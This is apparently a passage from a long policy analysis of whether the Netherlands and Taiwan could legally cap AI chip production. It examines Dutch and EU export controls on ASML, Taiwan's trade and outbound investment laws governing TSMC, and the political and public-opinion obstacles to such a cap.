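The first of two gaps is the EU itself, because "export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) confirmed that deliveries to other member states need no licence under the Dutch rules. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* explains that goods need a licence between member states only if they are on a much shorter list, Annex IV, which the Netherlands cannot change alone. Intel runs EUV machines in Ireland, and a joint venture led by TSMC is building a factory in Dresden. Europe is a small market for ASML today, but it would grow quickly if it became the only place where chipmakers could still get extra machines.

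The second gap, which could matter more, is that the EU has issued a general authorisation for most goods on the common list. Any exporter may use it to sell to a few friendly countries, including the United States and Japan, without a Dutch official deciding on the individual sale. A Dutch minister could still block machine sales to Taiwan and South Korea, but TSMC and Samsung also have factories in the United States. The EU would have to change the authorisation before a Dutch ceiling could cover those factories.

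Duration is less of a problem, because export law suits a cap that might last for decades far better than an emergency law does. The 2023 regulation has no expiry date, and individual licences run out, so the minister regularly gets a chance to tighten the policy.

The regulation does not provide for compensation. But since 2024, the Dutch General Administrative Law Act has required authorities to compensate for damage from lawful decisions if the loss goes beyond normal business risk and hits one party much harder than others. ASML could argue that a ceiling meets both conditions, as no other Dutch company makes such machines. The state would reply that export controls are a normal risk in this industry. That argument is convincing for refused sales to China, but less so for Taiwan.

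### Whether "public security" could justify a worldwide ceiling

So far the Dutch government has based its controls on who receives a machine and how it will be used. Explaining the 2023 rules, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited the use of advanced chips in weapons and the need to check the end user beforehand. Under a ceiling, a minister might approve one machine for TSMC and refuse an identical one a month later, even though neither the buyer nor the use had changed.

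The law leaves more room for this than current practice suggests. Article 3 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows a licence requirement for exports "to all or certain destinations", so a control need not single out particular countries. Schreinemacher mentioned other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, and did not limit them to weapons. In *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice held that public security includes external security, and that a serious disturbance of foreign relations can threaten it.

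Article 4 of the regulation also preserves member states' right to act under Article 10 of a separate 2015 EU regulation on exports. That article allows quantitative restrictions on grounds of public security, so EU law already permits a national ceiling on exports in principle.

The route for EUV machines is slightly different because they are on the common list, and Article 9 applies only to unlisted goods. For listed goods, the authorities must consider their country's international commitments and its foreign and security policy, among other things. If the Netherlands had joined a treaty that limited chipmaking equipment, a minister could cite it as such a commitment.

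ASML's lawyers would have good replies. The 1995 cases were about exports to Libya and Iraq, where the danger came from the buyer. To defend a ceiling, the government would have to show that the total number of machines is dangerous even when every buyer is friendly. It would also have to show that a milder measure, such as tracking the finished chips, would be inadequate. The explanation from 2023 would not help with either point, so the minister would need a new regulation with new reasons.

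A ceiling on exports would probably survive a court challenge if a treaty were in place and the EU closed the gaps for European and American buyers. Without a treaty, the minister would have to persuade judges that sales to allied countries endanger Dutch security while those countries' governments denied it.

### The crisis powers in the EU Chips Act

The Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission its own crisis powers over the chip industry. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the member states' governments can declare a semiconductor crisis by qualified majority. They can do so only if a shortage is serious enough to keep essential products from critical sectors such as health, energy or defence, and only after the Commission presents "concrete and reliable evidence". A declaration lasts up to twelve months, and the governments can extend it more than once.

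The Commission can then demand information about production, buy chips on behalf of several governments, or issue priority-rated orders. A factory that receives a priority-rated order must accept it at a fair price and fill it before any other. The factory is not liable to other customers for any delay this causes, but the order does not reduce the total number of chips it makes. None of the three powers would let the Commission cap output.

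In June 2026 the Commission proposed a successor, the Chips Act 2.0, which is still going through the legislative procedure. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that the crisis test and the three powers stay largely the same, but more companies could receive a priority-rated order. At present, such orders can bind chip factories with a special EU status and companies that agreed to accept them in return for public money. The proposal would extend that status to makers of equipment and materials, and a company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day. If one of ASML's projects gained the status, the Commission could order ASML to deliver certain machines sooner, but it still could not order the company to build fewer.

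The draft published by the Council of the EU also mentions possible "protective measures" in a shortage, which would mean restricting exports under the EU's general export rules. Such restrictions would keep chips in Europe without reducing the number made. A cap imposed by one European government might also trigger the crisis powers. Digital infrastructure is one of the critical sectors, so European governments could declare a crisis if the cap contributed to a shortage of AI chips that badly disrupted it.

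The Dutch cabinet broadly supports the proposal but finds it too defensive. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told parliament in *Fiche* (2026) that the cabinet wants Europe to keep and create "control points" in the global supply chain by building on its unique strengths. It also wants the next generation of chipmaking machines to be one of the EU's official "grand challenges". A coalition would need a control point to enforce a cap, but the cabinet values ASML's position as a source of income and influence, and both depend on the company continuing to grow.

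### ASML's standing at home

ASML is based in Veldhoven, just outside Eindhoven. It employs more than 40,000 people, over half of them in the Netherlands, and many suppliers around the city depend on its orders. The region has struggled to keep up with the company's growth and has too few houses, crowded roads and a full electricity grid.

In early 2024, ASML showed how much pressure it could put on the government. Parliament wanted to reduce a tax break for skilled foreign workers and limit the number of foreign students, but ASML relied heavily on recruits from abroad. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, warned publicly that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not find the people it needed in the Netherlands. In March, Dutch newspapers reported that ASML was considering expanding abroad and that ministers had started a project, code-named Beethoven, to prevent this.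 Later that month, the government announced a package of about 2.5 billion euros for housing, transport, the power grid and technical education. ASML then signed a letter of intent with the city of Eindhoven for a site with room for up to 20,000 more employees.

Ministers who capped ASML's output would be limiting growth that the state had just paid to accommodate. ASML could again threaten to expand abroad, and export law might not stop it from doing so, since the EU's general export authorisation for friendly countries can also cover technology. The threat would be much weaker if the United States and the other likely hosts had joined the cap.

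ASML's reaction to export limits has depended on how much revenue it stood to lose. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, ASML described the 2024 extension as an administrative change that would not affect revenue, because it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences it already needed. It has fought much harder against the MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American rules or face restrictions imposed by Washington. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

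According to the same article, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. A coalition that wanted to reduce chip output, not just slow its growth, could therefore include maintenance as well as new machines in a cap. This would be drastic because it would damage factories that their owners had bought and run lawfully.

Dutch politicians have largely taken ASML's side. Ministers were already lobbying in Washington in June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the reach of a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands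 would not be dictated to (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). Nicole Maes of the VVD called the bill disastrous for ASML "and therefore also for the Dutch economy" (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, 2026).

Part of this anger is about sovereignty, and a treaty that the Netherlands had negotiated and signed would resolve that. The other objections would remain. The government prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket limits, and a worldwide ceiling would be a blanket limit. If China stayed outside the agreement, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, could also repeat his argument that tighter controls speed up Chinese efforts to build rival machines.

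The earlier limits also have not tested how the country would react to a real cut, because ASML kept growing under them. China supplied nearly 11 billion euros of its revenue in 2025, or 33 per cent of 32.7 billion. For 2026 ASML expects roughly 9 billion from China, or about 20 per cent of 44 to 45 billion, while sales to everyone else rise by more than 13 billion. A cap would prevent ASML from replacing lost sales in this way. Holding sales at the 2025 level would cost it about 12 billion euros in 2026, more than a quarter of its expected revenue. This estimate is rough, because revenue also depends on prices and servicing, but it is almost twice the loss that Dassen feared from the servicing ban.

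### The works council and the unions

ASML's employees would have a say in how the company carried out a cut. Under the Dutch Works Councils Act, a company must ask its elected works council for advice before it substantially reduces its activities, and early enough for the advice to make a difference. If managers decide against the advice, they must wait a month before acting, and during that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, the court that suspended Nexperia's chief executive. The judges consider whether the company, after weighing the interests involved, could reasonably have reached its decision. If not, they can order it to withdraw the decision and undo the consequences.

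This right would matter most if the government asked for a cut without ordering one. The works council could then argue that managers had given up sales and jobs without having to, and it might well win. If the cap were binding, managers would have to make the cut, and the council could probably do no more than contest how they made it, such as which departments lost jobs, and delay the plan by some months.

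A Dutch employer that plans to dismiss at least 20 people in one region within three months must notify and consult the unions. ASML announced in January 2026 that it would cut about 1,700 jobs, roughly 4 per cent of its workforce. Most of the jobs were in the Netherlands. Many were management posts, because the company thought its organisation had become too slow and complicated. The unions objected that a company with record orders had no financial reason to dismiss anyone.

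If a cap led to job losses, the unions would probably direct much of their anger at the government and demand that it pay for redundancy schemes and retraining. They would struggle to stop the cap by striking. Dutch courts protect strikes over pay and working conditions, including some strikes against government measures that affect pay or conditions, but not purely political strikes. A strike would also be a poor way to put pressure on a government that wants fewer machines, because it would halt production.

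The job losses would depend on how low the cap was set. ASML expects its sales to grow by about 36 per cent in 2026, so a freeze at current output would mainly cancel future hiring, including many of the jobs planned for Eindhoven. A cap well below current output would lead to dismissals, and the suppliers around the city might suffer more than ASML. The company made a net profit of 5 billion euros in the third quarter of 2026 and could afford to keep its engineers through a few years of low sales.

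## Taiwan's legal powers over TSMC's exports and factories abroad

The Taiwanese government's clearest powers over chips, like the Dutch government's, are its export controls. It also reviews TSMC's plans for factories abroad. Officials could use these powers to hold back sales, since most of TSMC's customers are foreign, or to slow the company's expansion. But neither power lets them set how many wafers TSMC processes in Hsinchu or Tainan. They would need an emergency decree or a new law to do that.

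### What the Foreign Trade Act allows

Article 11 of the Foreign Trade Act makes free trade the rule but permits restrictions for reasons that include treaties, national defence, public security and "policy", a term that could cover nearly anything. The official English text, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), has four more articles that a government could use to limit chip exports.

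| Article | What the ministry may do | Main grounds | Legislature's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ban or control trade with named countries, if the cabinet agrees | National security | Ministry must seek it within a month |
| 6 | Suspend trade or take other necessary measures | War or disaster, danger to security, shortages, treaties, international cooperation | Ministry must seek it within a month |
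| 11 | Restrict exports of listed goods | Treaties, defence, public security, health, policy | Not required |
| 13 | Require permits for strategic high-tech goods | National security, international cooperation and agreements | Not required |
| 16 | Set export quotas | Trade negotiations, carrying out agreements | Not required |

Article 5 suits a dispute with a particular country. An output cap would require Taiwan to limit sales to friendly countries too, so a list of banned destinations would not help much.

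Article 6 is more flexible. It lets the ministry temporarily suspend trade in specific goods as well as with specific countries, according to another official translation, the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) in the Laws & Regulations Database of The Republic of China. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Enforcement Rules of the Foreign Trade Act* (2023) also allow it to limit quantities. For most of the grounds in Article 6, the ministry must show that Taiwan's economy is suffering or under threat. It does not have to show this when a treaty or international cooperation calls for the measure, which is useful because a cap would itself hurt the economy. The ministry must lift the measure once its cause has gone. If the cause is a treaty, that could take decades, and a court might reasonably ask how such a measure can be temporary.

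Exporters of strategic goods routinely deal with Article 13. The ministry publishes a list of these goods, and a company needs a permit to export one and must declare the buyer and the intended use. An ordinary permit lasts six months under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). A company with an approved compliance programme can get a permit that lasts three years and covers many buyers and countries.

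The officials who grant these permits mainly consider whether the goods could help someone build weapons. In November 2025 the trade office proposed adding 18 items to the export control list, including advanced chipmaking equipment. It said this was not a ban and that it would approve any export that carried no proliferation risk, according to *經濟部預告：先進半導體設備等18項列入高科技貨品出口管制清單*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. To enforce a cap, the office would also have to refuse exports that carry no such risk. Article 13 might support this, because one of its stated purposes is to carry out international agreements, but it would be a new use of the permit system.

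Export controls have so far largely left out AI chips, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Taiwan's special limits on exports to China covered only 12 kinds of goods, including polishing machines and photoresist strippers. The head of the trade office told legislators that these limits were meant to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive edge (UDN's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*). Ruling-party legislators have since proposed up to ten years in prison for unlicensed chip exports to China, according to UDN's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制*. At a November hearing on their bill, Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could already extend the controls by public notice under Article 13 (呂, in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*). In early December the ministry was still studying how to carry out the extension the government had announced in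 October.

The penalties do not suit a company of TSMC's size. Sending listed goods to a restricted region without permission can bring up to five years in prison. For other destinations, the maximum fine is NT$3 million, or about US$92,000. Lin compared the act's fines with a smuggling case in which the nominal buyer had ordered about US$2.5 billion of servers. The ministry can also suspend a company's exports and imports for between a month and a year. Suspending TSMC's trade would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, so the threat would hardly be believable over a small quota breach.

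### Enforcing an agreement that Taiwan has not signed

Article 5 of the enforcement rules takes account of Taiwan's diplomatic isolation. An "international treaty or agreement" can be one that Taiwan has signed with a foreign country. It can also be a convention that a multilateral organisation has signed and approved, even one in which Taiwan takes no part, as long as countries generally recognise and observe it.

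Taiwanese officials are used to working this way. They draw up the control list with reference to the Chemical Weapons Convention and four groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although Taiwan belongs to none of them. This is only a partial precedent, because Article 13 would let them draw up the same list on national security grounds alone.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably fail the test at first, because its two founding governments are neither a multilateral organisation nor countries in general. The ministry would have a much better case if most chip-producing and chip-buying states later joined and an international body adopted the agreement. The ministry could also try to avoid the definition by arguing that Taiwan was cooperating with the coalition, whatever the treaty's legal status. Articles 6 and 13 mention "international cooperation"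 separately from treaties, and the enforcement rules do not define it.

If the agreement did qualify, Article 16 would be the most useful part of the act. It allows the trade office to limit export quantities to carry out an agreement, with no time limit and no separate vote in the legislature. Taiwan used quotas in the textile trade for many years, when the United States and other importers restricted how much clothing they would accept. For AI chips, the ministry would define the chips by their performance, set a yearly number and divide it among exporters. The act requires an auction unless the agreement or another rule sets how to divide the quota. TSMC might be almost the only bidder, so the ministry would do better to write its own allocation rule.

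A quota would also take time to have an effect. Under Article 8 of the enforcement rules, an exporter that already has a valid permit, or has already collected payment for the goods, may still ship them unless another regulation provides otherwise. A company with a three-year permit could in theory keep exporting for most of three years, and chip buyers sometimes pay far ahead to reserve capacity. To prevent this, the ministry would have to override the exemption explicitly. It would also have to count servers, because Taiwanese firms build many AI chips into servers before export. The quota would not cover chips for data centres inside Taiwan.

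TSMC would have a serious legal objection. Under Article 23 of Taiwan's constitution, only a law can restrict people's rights, and the courts expect a statute to clearly authorise a ministry's rules. The company could argue that the legislature had trade deals in mind when it passed Article 16, and that a definition in a ministry's rules cannot turn that article into a power to enforce a security treaty. Taiwan is also a member of the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally prohibit export quotas, so the government would have to rely on the security exception in those rules.

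I expect a court would accept a moderate quota under a convention that most countries observed, but it would be much less likely to accept a deep cut based on a treaty between the United States and China that Taiwan's legislature had never approved.

The nearest real case is Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States of February 2026, in which Taiwan promised closer cooperation on export controls. The ministry now cites that promise and the Foreign Trade Act as its basis for planned limits on advanced chip exports, according to UDN's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸*. The promise concerns where chips go rather than how many Taiwan sells, but it is a case of an international agreement leading directly to plans for export limits.

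The same agreement commits Taiwan to keeping its rules consistent with the American foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology (UDN's *出口管制擬升級*). When a chip made in Taiwan falls under US export rules, the American customer applies to Washington for the licence. If the United States led a coalition to cap chip output, it could limit many of TSMC's shipments under its own law, whatever Taipei decided.

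### The chip curbs on South Africa

On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to ship a range of chips to South Africa. This was the first time it had imposed such controls on a country unilaterally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Weaponizes Chip Sector to Deter China on World Stage* (2025). South Africa had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the seat of government, and Taiwan said South Africa's actions had undermined its national and public security.

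Two days later Taipei suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. The dispute ended before the one-month deadline for sending a trade ban to the legislature could matter.

The episode is evidence that the government reads "security" broadly. The quarrel was about Taiwan's diplomatic standing, and nobody had suggested that South Africa would put the chips into weapons. If the government can restrict chips over the location of an office, it could presumably do so over the dangers of advanced AI. But nobody tested the curbs in court, and they would have cost TSMC next to nothing because South Africa buys very few Taiwanese chips. Taipei also used the curbs as a bargaining tool, which works because a government can offer to withdraw them, whereas a cap would have to stay in place even when customers and foreign governments offered Taiwan good reasons to lift it.

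### TSMC's factories abroad

Taiwanese companies have long needed approval for large investments abroad. The threshold was NT$1.5 billion, about US$46 million, when the legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act in April 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). The amended article requires prior approval for investments in certain countries, industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry sets the details by regulation. Companies only have to report other investments after making them.

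The ministry may refuse all or part of an investment, or attach conditions, if the investment would affect national security, harm the economy or interfere with the government's treaty obligations, or if the company has caused a major labour dispute that remains unresolved. If the factory's operation causes one of these problems after it opens, the ministry can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment.

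This power comes close to a production order. If Taiwan had joined a treaty that limited AI chips and TSMC's factory in Arizona exceeded its share, the ministry could order TSMC, as the parent company, to correct the breach, most obviously by making fewer chips. The official Chinese text, the Presidential Office's *產業創新條例增訂第六十七條之三條文* (2025), refers to treaties that Taiwan's government itself has concluded, so without one the ministry would have to rely on national security. The ministry would also need the American government to tolerate the order.

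The fines are again small. A company that invests without approval pays between NT$50,000 and NT$1 million. The ministry can fine a company up to NT$10 million (roughly US$300,000) each time it ignores an order to stop or breaks a condition of its approval. TSMC takes in that much within two minutes. It would probably obey anyway, because it depends on the government for land, water and electricity.

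The legislature also let the cabinet decide when Article 22 and its fines take effect. TechSpot reported in 2025 that the government expected them to take effect by the end of the year. In November 2025 a lawyer, Chen Yen-po, said that the ministry had still not updated its regulations and that TSMC's investments outside China remained largely unregulated (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025)). Chambers' legal guide *Investing In... 2026* still described the starting date as the cabinet's decision. Until the cabinet sets a date, the older, weaker version applies.

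#### From N-1 to N-2

Many reports connected the new Article 22 with the "N-1" rule, under which a factory abroad must use technology at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that policy in 2025. In November 2025, officials described a stricter N-2 rule, which requires a two-generation gap. With 2-nanometre chips in production in Taiwan, N-1 would allow 3-nanometre chips abroad, while N-2 would allow only the 5-nanometre family.

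Neither number appears in Article 22. Kung, the economy minister, said in February 2026 that officials had created N-1 for investments in China. He said that in practice they also ask for a gap in other countries, but that companies already develop and mass-produce a new process in Taiwan before taking it abroad (UDN's *台積日本廠直攻3奈米*). The rule therefore mostly matches what TSMC already does. In March the ministry let TSMC equip its second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, for 3-nanometre chips instead of the 6- to 12-nanometre chips the ministry had approved in 2024 (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). The factory is due to start production in 2028, when TSMC plans to be making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so even this upgrade would satisfy N-2.

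The rule also governs the age of the technology, not the number of chips. If the ministry applied it strictly, TSMC could build the same capacity in Taiwan, as the government wants. A cabinet spokesperson promised in February that Taiwan would keep 80 per cent of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity.

#### Has the state ever blocked TSMC?

Foreign Policy reported in November 2025 that the Taiwanese state had never blocked a TSMC investment. The ministry's decisions in the following year fit that claim. Besides the Kumamoto upgrade, it approved US$20 billion for a wafer factory and advanced packaging plant in Arizona in July (UDN's *經濟部通過200億美元增資美國TSMC 建置12吋晶圓廠及先進封裝廠*) and a joint venture with Sony in Japan in December (UDN's *經部放行4件重大對外投資案 總額逾23億美元*). When TSMC announced another US$100 billion investment in the United States in March 2025, the ministry took three days to comment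 and then only denied any involvement, according to the economist Lee Wen-chieh.

But the claim makes the state sound more passive than it has been. In the early 2000s, officials let TSMC build a factory in Shanghai only for older, smaller wafers, and they did not allow 0.18-micron technology there until the end of 2006, though TSMC's Chinese competitors were already using it. The government can evidently hold TSMC back for years when it regards the destination as a threat, but it has not tried to do so in a friendly country.

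When TSMC applied to change the process and capacity of its Kumamoto factory, the ministry approved 15,000 wafers a month, UDN's *投審會核准台積電300億美元投資案* reported. The new Article 22 would let officials make such a figure a binding condition. They could then cap each new foreign factory as they approved it, without a further law, if they had a good argument under one of the four grounds.

### Production inside Taiwan

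Until 2004, Taiwan had a law that would have made a domestic cap much easier. The National General Mobilisation Act, which the Nationalist government passed in 1942 during the war with Japan, let the state restrict or forbid the production of important goods. Its successor, the All-Out Defence Mobilisation Readiness Act, mainly requires ministries to plan for war, for example by recording what factories could supply. The government can mobilise the economy under it only if war or another grave emergency has begun or is imminent and the president issues an emergency decree.

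An emergency decree is the strongest power available. Under the constitution's Additional Articles, the president may issue one and take all necessary measures to avert an imminent danger to the state or the people, or to deal with a serious economic crisis. The cabinet must agree first, and the president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days. If the legislature refuses to approve it, the decree lapses at once. President Lee Teng-hui issued a six-month decree after the earthquake of September 1999.

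A president could limit production by decree, and no ordinary statute would prevent it, but the danger must be "imminent". If an AI system had just caused a disaster, halting AI chip production for a few months might well qualify. A precaution against systems that nobody has built yet probably would not, and a decree renewed for decades would amount to legislation by the president.

The government also has less visible influence over TSMC through the state-run science parks where its main factories stand. Companies in the parks lease their land and need approval for their investment plans. The park authorities use these approvals to make sure that companies build what they promised, so withdrawing one to idle a working factory would be hard to justify. Under Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act, the government would generally also owe compensation for losses if it revoked a lawful approval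 to protect the public interest.

Refusing new land is much easier, because no company has a right to demand that the state enlarge a science park. In 2023 TSMC gave up plans for a factory in Longtan after residents protested against the expansion of the park there. The government could also slow construction through environmental assessments, which already impose strict water-saving requirements on chipmakers. The cabinet could probably use these powers to freeze much of TSMC's growth in Taiwan, but not to cut its existing output. TSMC could still make more chips in its present buildings by replacing old equipment.

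### What a new law would need

A lasting limit on existing factories would therefore need a statute, which the constitution could allow. Article 15 protects property and the right to work, but Article 23 lets the legislature restrict such rights where necessary to avert an imminent crisis, protect other people's freedom, maintain social order or advance public welfare. A cap meant to prevent an AI catastrophe fits the public welfare ground fairly well, but, as in the Netherlands, the government would have to show that milder measures would not be enough.

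Article 145 of Taiwan's constitution supports a cap on chip output less than it appears to. It requires the state to restrict private enterprises by law if they harm the balanced development of the nation's wealth and people's livelihood. A supporter of a cap might cite TSMC's weight in the stock market, but that argument concerns economic concentration, not AI. The same article also requires the state to encourage and protect private production.

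The statute would have to define the limit on TSMC's output. A limit on advanced packages that contain high-bandwidth memory would be easier to apply than a limit on wafers, because TSMC also uses wafers to make many other products. Unlike an export quota, it would also cover chips sold within Taiwan. The law could require the legislature to renew the limit every few years, so that it could last as long as the treaty without looking like a permanent emergency measure.

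The compensation terms would be the hardest part to write. The Foreign Trade Act provides no compensation to exporters for quotas, and Article 22 provides none for a refused investment. But Taiwan's Constitutional Court has held that owners may be entitled to payment when a restriction on their property imposes a special sacrifice on them. In 2021 it applied this reasoning to people whose land the state had restricted to protect a historic building. TSMC could argue, as ASML could in the Netherlands, that a cap would fall almost entirely on one company.

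TSMC would also want a quick way to dispute the official count. Under the Foreign Trade Act, a company that receives a penalty can object, and the trade office must decide within 20 days. The company can then appeal and go to court. A similar procedure would suit a production limit. The fines would have to be much larger, perhaps a share of the revenue from every chip above the limit, because today's maximum is no more than the price of a few servers.

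## TSMC as Taiwan's "sacred mountain"

A law that limited TSMC's output would need a majority in Taiwan's legislature, and Taiwanese voters have unusually strong feelings about the company. Many call it the "sacred mountain that protects the country" (護國神山). Hwang explained in *TSMC dossier (10)*, a column for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that the phrase compares TSMC to the mountain range that runs the length of the island. The range weakens typhoons before they reach the western plain, where most people live.

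People who call TSMC Taiwan's "sacred mountain" usually believe that the island's economy depends on the company, and that the world needs its chips so badly that China would not dare attack. A cap on output would clearly threaten that economic contribution, but its effect on the risk of war is harder to predict.

### How much of the economy depends on TSMC

TSMC accounts for a tenth of Taiwan's national output, according to *Taiwanese capitalism heading for the AI cliff* (2026), an article critical of the boom by the Revolutionary Communist International, a Marxist group. Economists at South Korea's central bank calculated that Taiwan's information technology exports grew by 167.2 per cent in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, while all other exports grew by 20.2 per cent. Factory output rose by 82.3 per cent in the technology sector and by 5.5 per cent elsewhere.

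The same economists found that about 80 per cent of the increase in Taiwan's chip exports in the first quarter of 2026 came from shipping more chips, whereas South Korea's export growth came mainly from higher prices (Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chip boom jump-starts Taiwan's consumer spending, but not Korea's*). A cap on output would therefore stop the main source of Taiwan's recent growth. TSMC could recover some of the lost revenue by raising prices, but its suppliers, builders and new recruits depend on the company's expansion.

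Taiwan could not easily replace TSMC either, though people often talk about creating another sacred mountain. In a speech translated by the blog Interconnected, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that creating the company took people, opportunities and some luck, a combination so rare that it might not occur even once in a generation.

### Whether chips deter an attack

The belief that chips protect Taiwan from war is also known in English as the "silicon shield". Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, traces it to the journalist Craig Addison, who argued that the United States and other rich countries would want to prevent any attack that cut off their supply of electronics. A later version adds that China needs Taiwanese chips too, so it would hurt itself by attacking. Former president Tsai Ing-wen adopted the phrase in an essay for an American journal, according to the online magazine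 Domino Theory.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), the best recent argument that TSMC protects Taiwan, holds that the whole supply network deters China, with TSMC as one part of it. Unlike an oil field, TSMC's factories would be of little use to an army that seized them, because they need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and those countries could stop supplying them. Pham and Scholten think the deterrent weakens as China learns to make its own advanced chips and as the United States builds enough factories at home to manage without Taiwan.

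Analysts at the American think tank CFR also expect the factories to be useless to an invader. They accept that the chips make a war more expensive for China, but they think Beijing's determination to unify with Taiwan outweighs the economic cost. An article in Asia Times raises the possibility that the factories tempt Beijing, making an invasion more likely. An opinion writer in Taipei Times (2025) doubts the American half of the theory, because Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made advanced chips.

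The disagreement is mostly over how much economic damage Chinese leaders would accept, and nobody outside Beijing can measure that. China has not attacked, but it has many other reasons for restraint, including the risk of losing. Liu seems right to argue, more cautiously, that Taiwan's position gives other countries a reason to protect the island and also a reason to pressure it or build factories elsewhere.

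A cap would not necessarily weaken this protection. If it limited every producer in proportion, the world would have fewer AI chips but would still depend on Taiwan for the same share of them. If it also stopped China from expanding its own chip industry, China would depend on Taiwan for longer. But governments that had agreed to live with fewer AI chips might worry less about losing Taiwan's. They would still care about a war, because they would need Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and weapons, but Taiwanese voters would have good reason to ask whether a cap would leave them less protected.

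### What Taiwanese people told pollsters

In early 2025, the Foundation for the People (Taipei Times, 2025) and the Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation (*March 2025 Public Opinion Poll*, 2025) each ran a poll that asked about TSMC in some detail.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for the People, February 2025 | Is the chip industry an "economic central mountain range" that guards Taiwan against China? | 83.8% yes, 8.8% no |
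| Foundation for the People, February 2025 | Would chips prompt the United States and other Western countries to intervene if China attacked? | 62.5% yes, 30.8% no |
| Foundation for the People, February 2025 | Should the ministry let TSMC take its 2-nanometre process to the United States if President Trump pushes harder? | 84.8% no, 10.9% yes |
| Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation, March 2025 | What do you think of TSMC's extra US$100 billion investment in the United States? | 43.8% negative, 42.8% positive |
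| Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation, March 2025 | Will the investment help relations with the United States? | 61.9% yes, 31.8% no |

The February poll deserves some caution. Its organisers recruited 1,042 people through Facebook advertisements, and the foundation's chairman, Johnny Chiang, is a leading opposition politician. The question about the 2-nanometre process also mentioned pressure from Trump, which probably encouraged people to answer no. The March pollsters interviewed 1,079 people by telephone and asked a more neutral question.

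Even so, the gap between 84.8 per cent and 43.8 per cent is too wide for differences in method alone to explain. People seem to object much more to giving away TSMC's best technology than to TSMC building factories abroad. *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, from Stanford's APARC, reports that Wen-Chin Wu, a political scientist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, also found sharp disagreement over whether the American factories make Taiwan safer. Half of the respondents in another poll feared that TSMC would become "US-SMC", according to an October 2025 opinion article in the Taipei Times.

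None of these pollsters asked whether TSMC should make fewer chips. Their results are evidence of what people want to keep in Taiwan, but only indirect evidence of how people would react to a cap on output.

### How the parties use TSMC

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, keeps its distance from Beijing and relies on American support. Its main rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), wants closer ties with China. Since the elections of January 2024, the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) have together been able to outvote the DPP in the legislature.

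In a televised debate twelve days before those elections, the KMT's vice-presidential candidate, Jaw Shaw-kong, said that the DPP had provoked Beijing and frightened investors. He mentioned Warren Buffett, whose company had bought US$4.1 billion of TSMC shares and soon sold them. Jaw warned that companies such as TSMC would have to build abroad, which could hollow out Taiwan's economy. The DPP's candidate, Hsiao Bi-khim, replied that politicians should not use TSMC for political gain and that the company was also investing more at home (Lim (2024), in *‘Sacred mountain’ TSMC becomes a flash point in Taiwan’s election*).

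The KMT went further in March 2025, after TSMC announced the extra US$100 billion for its American factories. Fu Kun-chi, the party's leader in the legislature, told Premier Cho Jung-tai that the plan could not go ahead without the legislature's approval, though no law required it. According to Hioe (2025), Fu also described TSMC as a product of KMT rule, since the company dates from the party's decades of authoritarian government. Hioe, a critic of the KMT, thinks the party may try to take control of the state's TSMC shares from the cabinet.

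The DPP government has also refused to let too much chip production leave Taiwan. In October 2025 it rejected an American proposal to split production equally between the two countries. During trade talks in January 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, demanded that 40 per cent of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity move abroad. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun said this was impossible and that the most advanced processes would stay in Taiwan. The government refused even though it depends on the United States for its defence, which shows how determined it is to keep TSMC's main factories at home.

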